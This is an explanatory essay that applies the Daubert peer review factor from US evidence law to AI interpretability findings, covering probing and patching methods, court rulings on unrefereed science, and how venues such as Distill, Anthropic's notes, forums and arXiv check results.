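# Peer review and publication standards for AI interpretability findings posted on arXiv, forums and laboratory blogs

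## What is an interpretability finding, and what does the Daubert peer review factor ask?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the parts inside a trained model respond to and how they combine to produce an answer. An interpretability finding is a claim about what a model's internal parts represent or compute, supported by measurements of those parts or interventions on them. Many of the best-known findings first appeared as preprints, forum posts or company reports that no journal had reviewed. AI developers have begun to cite such findings when they argue that a model is safe.

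American courts have a similar problem with scientific testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Justice Harry Blackmun (1993), writing for the Supreme Court, explained how federal judges should screen such testimony and included peer review and publication among the factors to consider. The decision binds US federal courts, but nobody, including AI companies and their regulators, has to apply it to interpretability results outside a courtroom. It can still serve as a template, because Blackmun was writing for people who must judge scientific work outside their own fields.

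### How researchers look inside a model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. These intermediate numbers are called activations. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record all of its activations, but they come without labels. Most interpretability work is an attempt to label them and show that the labels are right.

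The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, then fit a weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum is high for true sentences and low for false ones. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that correlated with truth in those sentences. A good score does not show that the model uses the information.

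Unlike a probe, which can find only what its builder chose to look for, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no target chosen in advance. It is a second network that approximates a list of activations *x* as a sum, *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that direction in *x*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so only a few of the *f*'s are nonzero for any one token. Researchers call the dictionary entries features and usually name each one by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the name is an interpretation of those examples and can be wrong.

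A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The components are often attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads.

Activation patching is the usual way to test a claim about a circuit. The researcher runs the model on one input and stores an activation, then runs it on a second input, replaces the matching activation with the stored one, and checks how the output changes. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, the component carried information relevant to the difference between the two inputs. If the output doesn't change, either the component carried nothing relevant or another component compensated.

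For example, given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. By their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name. To test this by intervention, the team swapped in activations from similar sentences with other names and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. They also replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, and most of the preference remained. However, when they disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads partly compensated, which complicated the account.

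A finding like this can be wrong because the sentences are too uniform, the replacement activations are badly chosen, the measure of preference is misleading, or the description of what a head does is overstated. An outsider with the code, the data and some training in the field can check all of this.

### What Daubert decided

*Daubert* concerned Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that two families blamed for their children's birth defects. The lower courts had excluded some of the families' evidence because no journal had reviewed or published it. Most courts at the time followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about a forerunner of the polygraph, and admitted evidence from a new technique only if the technique had gained "general acceptance" in its field. All nine justices agreed that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had displaced that test.

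*Daubert* replaced the *Frye* test with a duty on the trial judge to make sure that scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. Justice Blackmun drew this duty from Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. The rule refers to scientific "knowledge", and he took that word to exclude subjective belief and unsupported speculation. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the National Academies' reference manual for federal judges, explains that under *Frye* a judge could essentially count how many scientists agreed, but after *Daubert* the judge has to understand the science well enough to assess it.

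In Daubert, Blackmun used "reliable" to mean trustworthy, which in scientific matters depends on validity. He noted that this differs from scientific usage, in which a procedure is usually called reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it shows what it purports to show. The distinction is useful for interpretability because a probe can return the same score on every rerun, and so be reliable in the scientist's sense, while the claim that the model uses the probed property remains unsupported.

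For evidence to be relevant, Blackmun also required a valid scientific connection, which he called "fit", between the evidence and the question in dispute. In his example, evidence about the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but without some further link, evidence that the moon was full will not help them decide whether a person was likely to behave irrationally that night. By the same reasoning, a sound account of how GPT-2 small picks between two names would help little in deciding whether a much larger model conceals its intentions.

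The current text of *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, requires the side offering the expert to show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last two conditions separate a method from its use. For example, a particular activation patching experiment could be poor even if the technique is sound.

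To help judges with reliability, Blackmun offered these considerations:

1. whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards exist, and whether people maintain them, to control how the technique operates;
5. how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

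Blackmun names peer review second, though some lists put it third. The number of factors also varies. Margaret Berger (2011), in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, the corresponding chapter of the manual's previous edition, counted four and treated general acceptance as an addition to them, while the National Academies now count five. These differences matter little, because Blackmun disclaimed any definitive checklist and called the inquiry flexible. Some factors apply to interpretability more easily than others. For example, a probe's error rate is the share of new cases it misclassifies, but it is much less clear what a circuit's error rate would be.

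### The passage on peer review

The families had asked the Court whether *Frye*, if it was still good law, required peer review. The Court held that *Frye* was no longer good law, which made the question moot, as Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out in a separate opinion. Blackmun's remarks on peer review are therefore general guidance, and he did not apply them to the experts in the case. Rehnquist would have left such guidance out. He complained that definitions of scientific validity and peer review lay far from judges' expertise, and he warned that lower courts customarily give the Supreme Court's general observations great weight.

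Under Blackmun's peer review factor, a court considers whether "the theory or technique has been subjected to peer review and publication". The factor concerns the theory or technique behind an expert's opinion, so a result that nobody has reviewed can still rest on a well-reviewed technique. For example, a researcher might apply a published form of activation patching to a new model and post the outcome the same week. Publication would count in the technique's favor under this factor, but whether the researcher applied it properly would remain a separate question.

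Blackmun then adds in parentheses that publication is "but one element of peer review", so he evidently takes peer review to include more than acceptance by a journal. He says that publication is not a *sine qua non* of admissibility, meaning that a court may admit unpublished work, and he gives two kinds of reasons.

Justice Blackmun wrote in *Daubert* that publication does not necessarily correlate with reliability, and that some sound but innovative theories are never published. For the second point he cites a 1990 article by David Horrobin on how peer review can suppress innovation. Susan Haack, a philosopher who also teaches law, retells some of the cases behind that worry in *Peer Review and Publication* (2007). Hans Krebs's 1937 paper on the citric-acid cycle, the work that led to his Nobel Prize, was rejected at least once. An early paper identifying B lymphocytes, a kind of immune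 cell, appeared in *Poultry Science* after leading journals had turned it down.

Blackmun adds that some propositions are "too particular, too new, or of too limited interest to be published". Many interpretability findings fit this description. For example, a claim about one feature in one version of a commercial model is very particular, and the company may replace the model before a referee responds. This can explain why a claim was not published, but it does not give anyone reason to believe the claim.

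Blackmun writes that submitting work to the scrutiny of the scientific community is part of good science, "in part because it increases the likelihood that substantive flaws in methodology ...". This is the one benefit he names, and it offers a way to judge substitutes for a journal. In the Mary-and-John example, useful scrutiny would mean that somebody competent asked whether the replacement sentences were well chosen, or whether the circuit still works on sentences built differently. Review in which such questions are asked and answered does what Blackmun wanted, with or without a journal, while a journal's approval would be worth little if its reviewers never asked them.

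His conclusion is moderate. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal, or the lack of it, is relevant to scientific validity and does not settle it.

### Refereeing and community scrutiny

Haack distinguishes two activities that that passage calls "peer review". In the narrow sense, peer review is refereeing, in which chosen experts assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. In the broad sense, it is community scrutiny, in which other researchers test, criticize and reuse a result over the long run. Refereeing is only a small part of this scrutiny.

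The National Academies' *How Science Works* (2025), another chapter of the judges' manual, describes how journals review submissions. An editor first decides whether a submission is on topic and sufficiently sound and important. If it is, the editor sends it to specialists with no known conflict of interest, who recommend acceptance, rejection or changes. Authors, referees and editor may go back and forth for months. Competition can be severe, and *Science* accepted 6.4% of the articles it received in 2021. A journal may therefore reject a paper for lack of space or general interest, so a rejection does not establish that the paper is poor.

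Acceptance doesn't guarantee much either. Haack cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave the classic defence of refereeing in 1946. Even he claimed only that referees maintain a minimum standard by keeping out work they consider unsound or irrelevant. Referees generally assume that authors are honest. The National Academies cite a 2006 *Nature* paper on the cause of Alzheimer's disease that passed review with allegedly manipulated images. Serious doubts about its validity arose only in 2021, and it was retracted in 2024.

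Community scrutiny continues after refereeing ends. The same chapter follows the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons, a class of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, which Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published in *Nature* in 1974. Most of the checking came after publication, and a referee reading the original manuscript could not have done it. Other groups ran laboratory experiments, built the idea into models of the atmosphere and collected measurements to test the models' predictions. Rowland and Molina found that some older measurements they had relied on were inaccurate, and the modellers had to update their work. The core of the hypothesis held up, though many details changed.

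Blackmun switches between the two senses without saying so. When he refers to the scrutiny of the scientific community, he means the broad sense, but his closing sentence is about peer-reviewed journals. Haack wishes he had made the distinction explicit, though she thinks he is right that serious flaws in method are more likely to come to light eventually if other scientists can examine the work.

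She objects that "eventually" is of little use to a court. Survival under long scrutiny may be the best sign of validity available to a layperson, but lawsuits tend to depend on science that is still in dispute, and even scientists cannot tell which disputed claims will survive. Blackmun recognized this tension, observing that scientific conclusions are always open to revision, while the law must resolve disputes "finally and quickly".

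Anyone who must decide by a certain date whether to release an AI model is closer to a judge than to a scientist, because the decision can't wait for further research. An interpretability finding about that model may be only a few weeks old, too new for other researchers to have scrutinised it much. Haack notes that reliability, in the ordinary sense of the word, is a matter of degree, whereas a judge must either admit testimony or exclude it. A company or regulator has more freedom and can give a new finding some weight, then revise that weight as criticism comes in.

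Testimony can be admissible even if the research behind it was not refereed, but the National Academies point out that the experts may then have to explain their methods more fully, and the judge has to assess the explanation. If no competent community has yet examined the research, the judge may have to scrutinize it or ask someone else to.

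## How have courts applied the peer review factor?

Judges have disagreed about how much a journal's approval is worth, including in the Bendectin litigation. The families lost in two lower courts, persuaded the Supreme Court to set that result aside, and then lost again.

### The Bendectin rulings

Merrell Dow, which made Bendectin, relied on a physician who had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients. None of the studies had found that the drug caused malformations. The families did not dispute this. They answered with eight experts, some of whom had recalculated the data in published studies and said there was a link. In 1989 the federal trial court refused to admit these reanalyses because nobody had published or peer-reviewed them, as Blackmun later recounted.

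The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed in 1991. The families argued that reanalysis was a generally accepted technique and so was admissible even under the old *Frye* test. The judges replied that scientists accept a reanalysis only after others in the field have verified and scrutinized it. They also cited other appeals courts that had rejected unpublished reanalyses of the Bendectin data, given the weight of published studies on the other side. Their caution was reasonable, because anyone who recalculates other people's data has to choose which data to use, and that choice can determine the result.

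When the case reached the Supreme Court, Daryl Chubin and others filed an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to the case. They criticized the lower courts' reliance on journals. In the passages that Haack quotes, they described refereeing as a convenient starting point for scientific debate and denied that publication gives any assurance that data, methods or analyses are accurate. They said that journals sometimes publish mistakes and even fraud because editors have to save money and keep to a schedule. They added that ten or twenty journals may reject a paper before one accepts it. If so, a judge learns little from the mere fact that a paper was published.

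Haack thinks Blackmun paid attention to this brief, because he hedged so carefully about publication. The Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's ruling and sent the reanalyses back to that court, because both lower courts had looked almost exclusively at general acceptance, which they had gauged by publication and by other courts' decisions.

In the Ninth Circuit's second opinion, Judge Alex Kozinski (1995) conceded that refereeing does not guarantee correct conclusions and that much published research fails to hold up. But he wrote that acceptance by a reputable journal, after the usual refereeing, is a significant sign that other scientists take the work seriously and that it "meets at least the minimal criteria of good science". He thought referees might well have caught the glaring arithmetical errors in testimony from other Bendectin cases.

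Kozinski put at least as much weight on why the experts had done the research. None of them claimed to have studied Bendectin and limb defects before lawyers hired them to testify in this or related cases. Although he accepted that experts are usually paid to testify, he reasoned that a scientist who reaches a finding before anyone offers a fee is less likely to have been biased towards the client, and that the earlier record limits how far the scientist can tailor the finding later. Independent research must also meet standards to attract funding. And because few scientists are usually working on any one question, a party can look only so far for an expert who supports the conclusion it wants.

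He made an exception for fields such as fingerprint and DNA analysis, whose practitioners work mainly for the courts. Interpretability research that a company does to support releasing its own model falls somewhere in between. The company has a stake in the result, but studying models is also its researchers' ordinary work.

Kozinski also considered the excuses for not publishing. He accepted Blackmun's point that a study may be too recent or of too little interest for a journal, but found that neither excuse applied. The litigation had gone on for more than a decade. The experts, one of whom had 125 formal papers, had published plenty on other subjects. Evidence that a drug taken by some 17.5 million pregnant women caused birth defects would have interested almost any medical journal. His reasoning is useful for judging the excuse of novelty, which is good for a three-week-old finding but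 weakens every year.

An expert whose research was neither peer-reviewed nor independent of the lawsuit could still get testimony admitted by explaining precisely how he or she reached the conclusion and pointing to an objective source, such as a treatise or a professional association's policy statement, to show that at least a recognized minority of scientists work that way. The families' experts had offered only assurances that their methods were standard.

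Kozinski's well-known remarks on peer review in the 1995 ruling did not settle the case for most of the families' experts, although Haack's summary suggests that the families lost because their experts had not published. He wrote that he would have been inclined to give most of the experts another chance to defend their methods, because they had prepared their evidence while *Frye* was still the law, but he excluded them for lack of fit. California law required proof that Bendectin had more likely than not caused these particular injuries. Statistically, the drug had to more than double the risk of limb defects, from about one birth in a thousand to more than two, and none of the statistical experts claimed that it did. The one expert whom Kozinski excluded purely on scientific grounds had offered no testable explanation of how he ruled out other causes.

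### Why Haack thinks the factor gives judges little help

Haack accepts nearly everything Blackmun wrote about peer review, but doubts that a judge can make much use of it. Blackmun did not say whether the witness's own work must have been refereed or whether a witness may rely on other people's refereed work. It is also unclear how a judge should treat an article that a refereed journal published without review, such as an invited paper or one the editor simply chose to print.

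Courts have applied the peer review factor inconsistently. In 1997 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours, overturned the exclusion of an expert who had written nothing on his topic, because widely accepted knowledge about organophosphates supported his opinion. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence despite hundreds of articles on polygraphs, many of them peer-reviewed. Other judges have admitted testimony partly because peer-reviewed work supported it, or excluded testimony partly because none did. All of these judges could cite the same paragraph of *Daubert*. In a more recent example, a court hearing claims about the weedkiller Roundup excluded an expert whose opinions had appeared in peer-reviewed work, according to a law firm's commentary, Faegre Drinker's *Peer Review Can't Save "Junk Science" from FRE 702 Judicial Gatekeeping*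 (2024).

The mixed results matter more because refereeing is a limited check. According to figures that Haack cites from 1990, referees for one public health journal spent about 2.4 hours on a manuscript, and most medical journals did not independently check authors' statistics. Referees also cannot repeat an experiment.

Her main example is a trial of the painkiller Vioxx that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in November 2000. The report left out three heart attacks among patients who took the drug. Including them raised their heart attack rate from 0.4% to 0.5%, against 0.1% for patients on an older drug, and contradicted the report's claim that only people already at risk had more heart attacks. The missing cases were on the US drug regulator's website from February 2001. That June a pharmacist asked the journal to correct the article, but the editors declined to publish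 her letter. They did not issue an expression of concern until December 2005, more than a year after the manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug. By then the journal had sold 929,000 reprints of the article, most of them to Merck. For more than four years, a court that checked only whether the study had passed peer review would have been reassured, even though data on the regulator's website undermined the study.

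Haack's other main case is *Blum v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a Bendectin suit that began in Pennsylvania's state courts in 1982. Pennsylvania still followed *Frye*, so the company argued that the Blums' experts disagreed with the scientific consensus. The Blums' lawyers replied that the company had manufactured the consensus by paying for favorable research and supporting journals with doubtful peer review. In 1996 the trial judge, Bernstein, reviewed the testimony of the company's own experts.

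One expert witness acknowledged that his published study of Bendectin was "less than good". Another testified that the drug does not cause birth defects, then admitted that his own article reported a statistically significant association with cataracts, underdeveloped lungs and abnormally small heads. A third, whose university unit had received more than $1.5 million from the drug's manufacturer, had grouped women who took the drug while their babies' limbs were forming with women who took it later. By his own testimony, a drug taken after that stage could not cause a limb defect, so including the later group could only dilute any effect. Other researchers had criticized the study for this in print.

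While three leading medical journals were considering and rejecting a study favorable to Bendectin, its author was asking Merrell Dow for money and pointing out that publication might save the company large sums in court. *Teratology*, a less prestigious journal, eventually accepted the paper. Its editor had been a retained expert for the company for eighteen years. He had used his position to publish one of his own articles without refereeing and had sent the draft of another to the company's lawyer for editing.

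Bernstein concluded that a company can create a scientific consensus by buying research and manipulating the literature. The company still won in 2000, when the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the Blums' expert evidence was inadmissible under *Frye*, although it thought *Daubert* might arguably have let the evidence in. The case also doesn't establish that Bendectin was harmful, since a biased literature can still be right. But counting refereed articles would not have revealed the problems with the literature, which came out because someone asked who had paid for the research, who had refereed it and which journals had rejected it.

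### A lie detector with refereed papers behind it

In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), the Sixth Circuit considered a claim that brain measurements could detect deception, which resembles claims made in interpretability research. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist charged with healthcare fraud, had undergone functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Steven Laken, the head of a company that sold fMRI lie-detection tests, wanted to testify that Semrau was generally truthful when he denied cheating the government.

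Magistrate Judge Pham, who heard the evidence at the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee (2010), counted testing and peer review in Semrau's favor, though a footnote in his report shows how small the literature was. The first refereed article had appeared in 2001. Researchers reported thirteen studies between then and 2008, each with five to thirty-one subjects, and only three tried to distinguish truthful from deceptive answers in individual subjects. The rest gave group averages, which do not reveal how many individuals showed the pattern. More studies had come out since 2008. On appeal the government did not challenge the finding on peer review, but it pointed out that Laken had produced most of the research.

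Pham recommended excluding the testimony anyway, the trial court did so, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, when a bad result can mean prison instead of the loss of a small reward. Laken had also departed from his own studies by testing Semrau, who was 63, when their subjects were between 18 and 50, and by running a third scan after the second indicated deception.

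The refereed papers affected the outcome, partly against the side that relied on them. Laken and his co-authors had written in one article that their mock crime did not match the jeopardy of real-world testing, and the judges quoted this statement. The same study had found an accuracy of 71%, while earlier ones had found 86% to 97%. Similarly, a refereed paper could show through sound research that a probe detects lies researchers have told a model to produce, but give no error rate for lies the model produces in ordinary use.

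### Studies by people with an interest in the result

The judges in *Semrau* did not have to decide whether it mattered that the test's seller had written most of the papers. The Sixth Circuit faced that question directly in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Police found a pistol in a house where Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon, was living. The gun carried DNA from three people, too mixed for an examiner to separate reliably by eye. A program called STRmix calculated that the DNA was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was one of the three than if he was not.

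The trial court excluded this result. For the peer review factor, it wanted studies by people independent of the program's developers, but it was more concerned about whether the Michigan State Police laboratory had validated the program for samples like this one. Several scholars of forensic evidence supported the exclusion on appeal in a brief about testing and peer review, according to Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020).

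The Sixth Circuit reversed. It held that the peer review factor "does not demand independent authorship", because anonymous scientists independently review an article's methods, data and conclusions. The judges said that independent studies help but are not essential, and that publication in a refereed journal typically satisfies the factor by itself. More than 50 refereed articles had dealt with STRmix, at least two of them written by people with no connection to its development. The program's main developer was a civil servant in New Zealand, but the judges said that a for-profit developer would not have changed their view, noting that many medical advances have come from private companies.

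This is a fair reading of *Daubert*, but it is generous about what refereeing can do, because an anonymous referee reads what the developer submits and cannot see tests that the developer ran and left out. However, the judges had more to consider than who wrote the articles. One refereed article compiled validation results from 31 independent laboratories, and the defense had not complained about its access to the source code or its ability to run its own tests.

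The Third Circuit's *United States v. Anderson* (2026) goes further. It concerned TrueAllele, a commercial competitor of STRmix. The government presented 42 validation studies, eight of them peer reviewed. Its expert, who founded the company that makes TrueAllele, had helped write seven of those eight. The judges called this "of little consequence" for admissibility and left it for cross-examination at trial. Here too, there were checks besides peer review. The company had run the same DNA profiles through five unaffiliated programs and got similar results, and the defense could use a computer running TrueAllele to test it on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. The judges did not require the company to hand over its source code.

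*Anderson* also recently applied a rule that has been getting stricter. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), *Daubert* and the amendments to Rule 702, the latest from 2023, have gradually but significantly changed how federal courts treat expert evidence. Experts explained both DNA programs in court. In August 2025, a federal rules committee published a proposed Rule 707, with public comments due by February 2026, which would apply Rule 702's reliability conditions to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.

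### Unpublished studies and drafts

Some courts have counted exposure outside refereed journals as peer review. In *United States v. Bonds* (1993), an early DNA case, the Sixth Circuit accepted articles on the FBI's procedures because all of them had exposed the procedures to the scientific community, although many had not appeared in refereed journals in the strict sense. The same court later quoted *Bonds* in *Gissantaner*, where it called submission to the community's scrutiny the key to the factor. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit said that research begun before a lawsuit may be reliable without peer review. Preprints were then still rare outside physics and related fields, but the courts' reasoning would cover a preprint that other researchers had read and tested.

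A preprint that nobody has examined would not obviously satisfy the peer review factor. In 2000, a federal trial judge came close to treating the opportunity for review as review itself when he held that fingerprint identification satisfies the factor because any other qualified examiner could compare the prints and might disagree. Haack thinks this stretches "peer review" beyond all reasonable limits. She has a point, since being able to check something does not show what a check would find.

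Kozinski was stricter about publication, counting only recognized journals that require genuine refereeing for acceptance. A court took a similar attitude in a dispute over the National Basketball Association's COVID-19 vaccine policy, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Epidemiology experts testimony consisted of unreliable recitations of scientific studies*. The judge remarked that one study cited against the policy was not peer reviewed. The judge also explained that the study did not dispute the data showing that vaccination reduced the risk of infection, an objection that would apply even if the study had been peer reviewed.

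A draft can also change after a court has relied on it, a problem the Third Circuit encountered in *Anderson*. The defense there relied on *United States v. Russell* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit had faulted the admission of STRmix evidence without a hearing. In deciding that the error mattered, the Ninth Circuit relied heavily on a 2021 draft report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The agency had raised a concern in the draft about the lack of established criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. It omitted that concern from the final report, published in December 2024, but still noted a shortage of public data for outside assessment. Preprints and blog posts can also change after someone has relied on them.

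### What a judge would ask about an unrefereed study

Haack's complaint about most rulings is that judges did not ask what refereeing, or its absence, meant in the case before them. She lists questions that they could have asked. Together with the rulings above, they suggest what a judge would want to know about a study that no journal has reviewed:

- Why has no journal refereed it? It may be too new, or the authors may never have submitted it. If journals rejected it, which ones, and on what grounds?
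- Have referees examined the technique, even if they have not examined this use of it?
- Who did the work and who paid for it? Did the authors begin before anyone needed a particular answer?
- Do the authors explain each step, including which data they left out, and can they point to anyone outside their own group who works the same way?
- Has a competent outsider actually examined the study, and what did that person find?
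- Can a sceptic run the method on cases of his or her own choosing?
- Did the authors test the method under conditions like those in which someone now wants to rely on it?
- Are researchers in the field still arguing about whether the method is valid at all?
- Is this the latest version, and has anyone criticized, corrected or withdrawn it since?

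## Where are interpretability findings published, and why so often outside journals?

Distill, a refereed online machine learning journal that volunteers ran from 2016 to 2021, suited interpretability research and published some of the early work on circuits. Its editors stopped accepting submissions partly because they thought most authors would do better to self-publish. One of the editors, Chris Olah, went on to do so with colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Other researchers use arXiv, forums or conference workshops, which differ widely in what is checked before a result appears.

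### How Distill reviewed an article

Distill published web pages instead of PDFs. Many had interactive diagrams, and some linked to notebooks where readers could run and change the authors' code in a browser. The editors reported in Distill (2018) that more than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook by August 2018, about 3% of those who viewed the articles with such links. Haack's point that referees cannot repeat an experiment applies less here, because a reader could sometimes run a new experiment within minutes.

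According to Distill's submission guide, which is still online, an editor first judged whether an article looked suitable, then chose outside reviewers. The reviewers considered whether it advanced discussion among researchers, how well it communicated, and its scientific integrity. Integrity required accurate results, a general description of the work that matched them, and openness about weaknesses. The general description in an interpretability paper can easily be wrong even when the measurements are correct.

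Reviewers and authors corresponded on GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing code. When the editors published an article, they also made the reviewers' objections and the authors' replies public. If an article was never published, its authors decided whether to share the reviews.

Review continued after publication. Readers could raise objections on GitHub, and if an author did not address a serious one, the journal might display it in the margin of the article.

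### Why its editors stopped

The editors of Distill were exhausted, and in July 2021 they announced a one-year break that has since become indefinite (Olah and three others, *Distill Hiatus*, 2021). They had spent more than 50 unpaid hours helping with the diagrams and prose of some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. After coaching an author for weeks, an editor then had to accept or reject the article. The journal dropped its formal mentoring policy in 2018, but every article still took a lot of work, and by 2021 the editors thought their review process had become nearly as slow as a typical journal's.

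Distill's editors wrote a fair share of its articles, because few people had both the research and the design skills it wanted. Editors could not handle their own submissions, so an independent "acting editor" took over. Critics still accused the journal of promoting the people who ran it, and the team held back several articles that it thought readers would value. Self-publishing avoids this problem, because readers don't expect an author's own website to be neutral, but it also means that no independent editor handles the paper.

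The founders had hoped that publication in a journal would make institutions take unusual formats seriously. After four years they concluded that it made little difference. Some institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and more conservative ones weren't persuaded even when a journal had published it.

The editors also doubted that refereeing catches errors well. They suggested concentrating review on controversial and important papers, because in their experience reviewers spent "orders of magnitude more energy" on papers they felt mattered to the field. They expected self-publication to become normal for most other papers, as it already had in many areas of physics. Authors often ask colleagues for comments before submitting, and the editors found this informal review faster than formal review, because the author wants the paper out and organises it quickly, and more constructive,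 because the colleague is trying to help someone they know.

However, a colleague who wants to help may also be gentle, and the author is free to ignore the advice. Distill's notice draws on the experience of one small journal, which had published 12 papers by August 2018, and its editors reported suspicions about refereeing but no measurements. Design work that most journals never attempt caused much of their exhaustion. Their account is therefore better evidence against Distill's way of running a journal than against refereeing in general.

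### Laboratory websites and forums

In 2018 Distill's editors had also worried that its high expectations might discourage authors from sharing results until they were very mature. Anthropic's interpretability team later began posting immature results in monthly collections of short notes on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where it also publishes longer papers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the collection for April of that year, the team asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague talking "for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". It expected to publish more about some of them and said it would probably never write a paper about others. The team makes the same request at the start of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), from October of that year.

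In one of the April 2024 notes, Jack Lindsey tested whether a model uses the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, or whether they only mean something to people. He switched features off or doubled their strength in a small four-layer model and measured how much worse its predictions became. He compared this with the effect of random changes to the activations. He wrote that these were arguably a weak comparison, because a sparse autoencoder's features probably lie in directions that matter more anyway, so he added a stronger one. The features influenced the model more than chance would predict. Lindsey called the results preliminary, and a referee would probably have asked for larger models, but publishing informally let other researchers use the result straight away.

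In another note from the same month, the team reports problems with the training method in one of its longer papers, *Towards Monosemanticity*. With large dictionaries, the method often produced many features that almost never became active, or many near-duplicates. The team offers a better method but says it had not tested every choice separately, and describes one starting value as "set in an unprincipled way". Anyone who trusted the paper and skipped the notes because of their disclaimer would have missed this warning, which deserved attention even though the disclaimer is a good reason to give positive results less weight.

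In the October 2025 collection, Nikhil Bhargava and colleagues described a way to start training a sparse autoencoder from real activations instead of random numbers. In a line dated 3 November, they thank Lee Sharkey, another interpretability researcher, for pointing out related earlier work by Peigné, and explain what their note adds to it. A good referee might have caught the omission before publication, but Sharkey caught it soon afterwards, and the dated line lets later readers see the change. Outsiders cannot rerun the main experiment, though, because the team used a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose parameters Anthropic has not released.

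Some laboratory notes named team members as editors, so someone other than the authors had read them. But the company decides who checks a report before it appears and how thoroughly, even when it invites outside experts to comment. A journal would also have struggled to find independent referees. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their answers. Its own team had 17 people, about a third of that total.

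AI safety researchers can post studies and critiques on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites, without a referee's approval. Readers respond in comments under the post. A post may get close attention from a competent reader or none, so an outsider has to read the comments to find out.

### What arXiv checks

arXiv's moderators do not peer review submissions or give authors feedback, although a preprint there looks more official than a forum post. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, a page on arXiv's website, hundreds of subject experts quickly check that submissions are in the right category and likely to interest professional researchers. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes online.

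The research institute Data & Society quotes a description of this filter as less "peer review" than "career review". In a close-knit field, an experienced moderator can often tell quickly whether an author knows the literature and the usual methods. That helps keep out people who claim, for example, that Einstein was wrong, but it is much less likely to catch a competent researcher's bad choice of replacement activations in a patching experiment.

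arXiv has tightened its rules because AI tools have made papers much easier to produce. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, counted 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets arising from them. These figures cover every subject on arXiv, not only AI. From 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month. Even so, October brought a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A cap of this kind restrains prolific authors but does nothing about a growing number of people who each submit one or two papers.

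First-time submitters to arXiv also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Until January 2026 they needed only an email address from a reputable institution, as Library Learning Space (2026) explained. The new requirement may deter fraud, but an endorsement is not a review of the submitter's experiment.

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section, where most interpretability preprints go, has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has refereed and accepted them. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported arXiv's complaint that many of these papers were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule does not cover research findings, so a researcher can post a claim to have found a circuit for deception without peer review, but needs it to post an essay on what standards interpretability research should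 meet.

Authors who submit unchecked text from a language model to arXiv now risk a year's suspension. In CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model about filling in the real numbers. 404 Media reported that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, wrote that authors are responsible for errors and misleading content that AI tools put into their papers. The penalty may well reduce careless submissions, but it would not stop a paper that has genuine references and misinterprets real numbers.

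### Conferences, workshops and a journal

Most refereed machine learning papers appear at annual conferences. Most conferences and workshops make only accepted papers public, but the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) releases every submission after making its decisions, including rejected and withdrawn papers, with the reviews and authors' names. Outsiders can therefore look up the referees' criticisms of a finding that went through ICLR.

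Workshops run alongside the conferences, with their own organisers and reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026) received 247 workshop proposals for 44 places, up from about 150 the year before.

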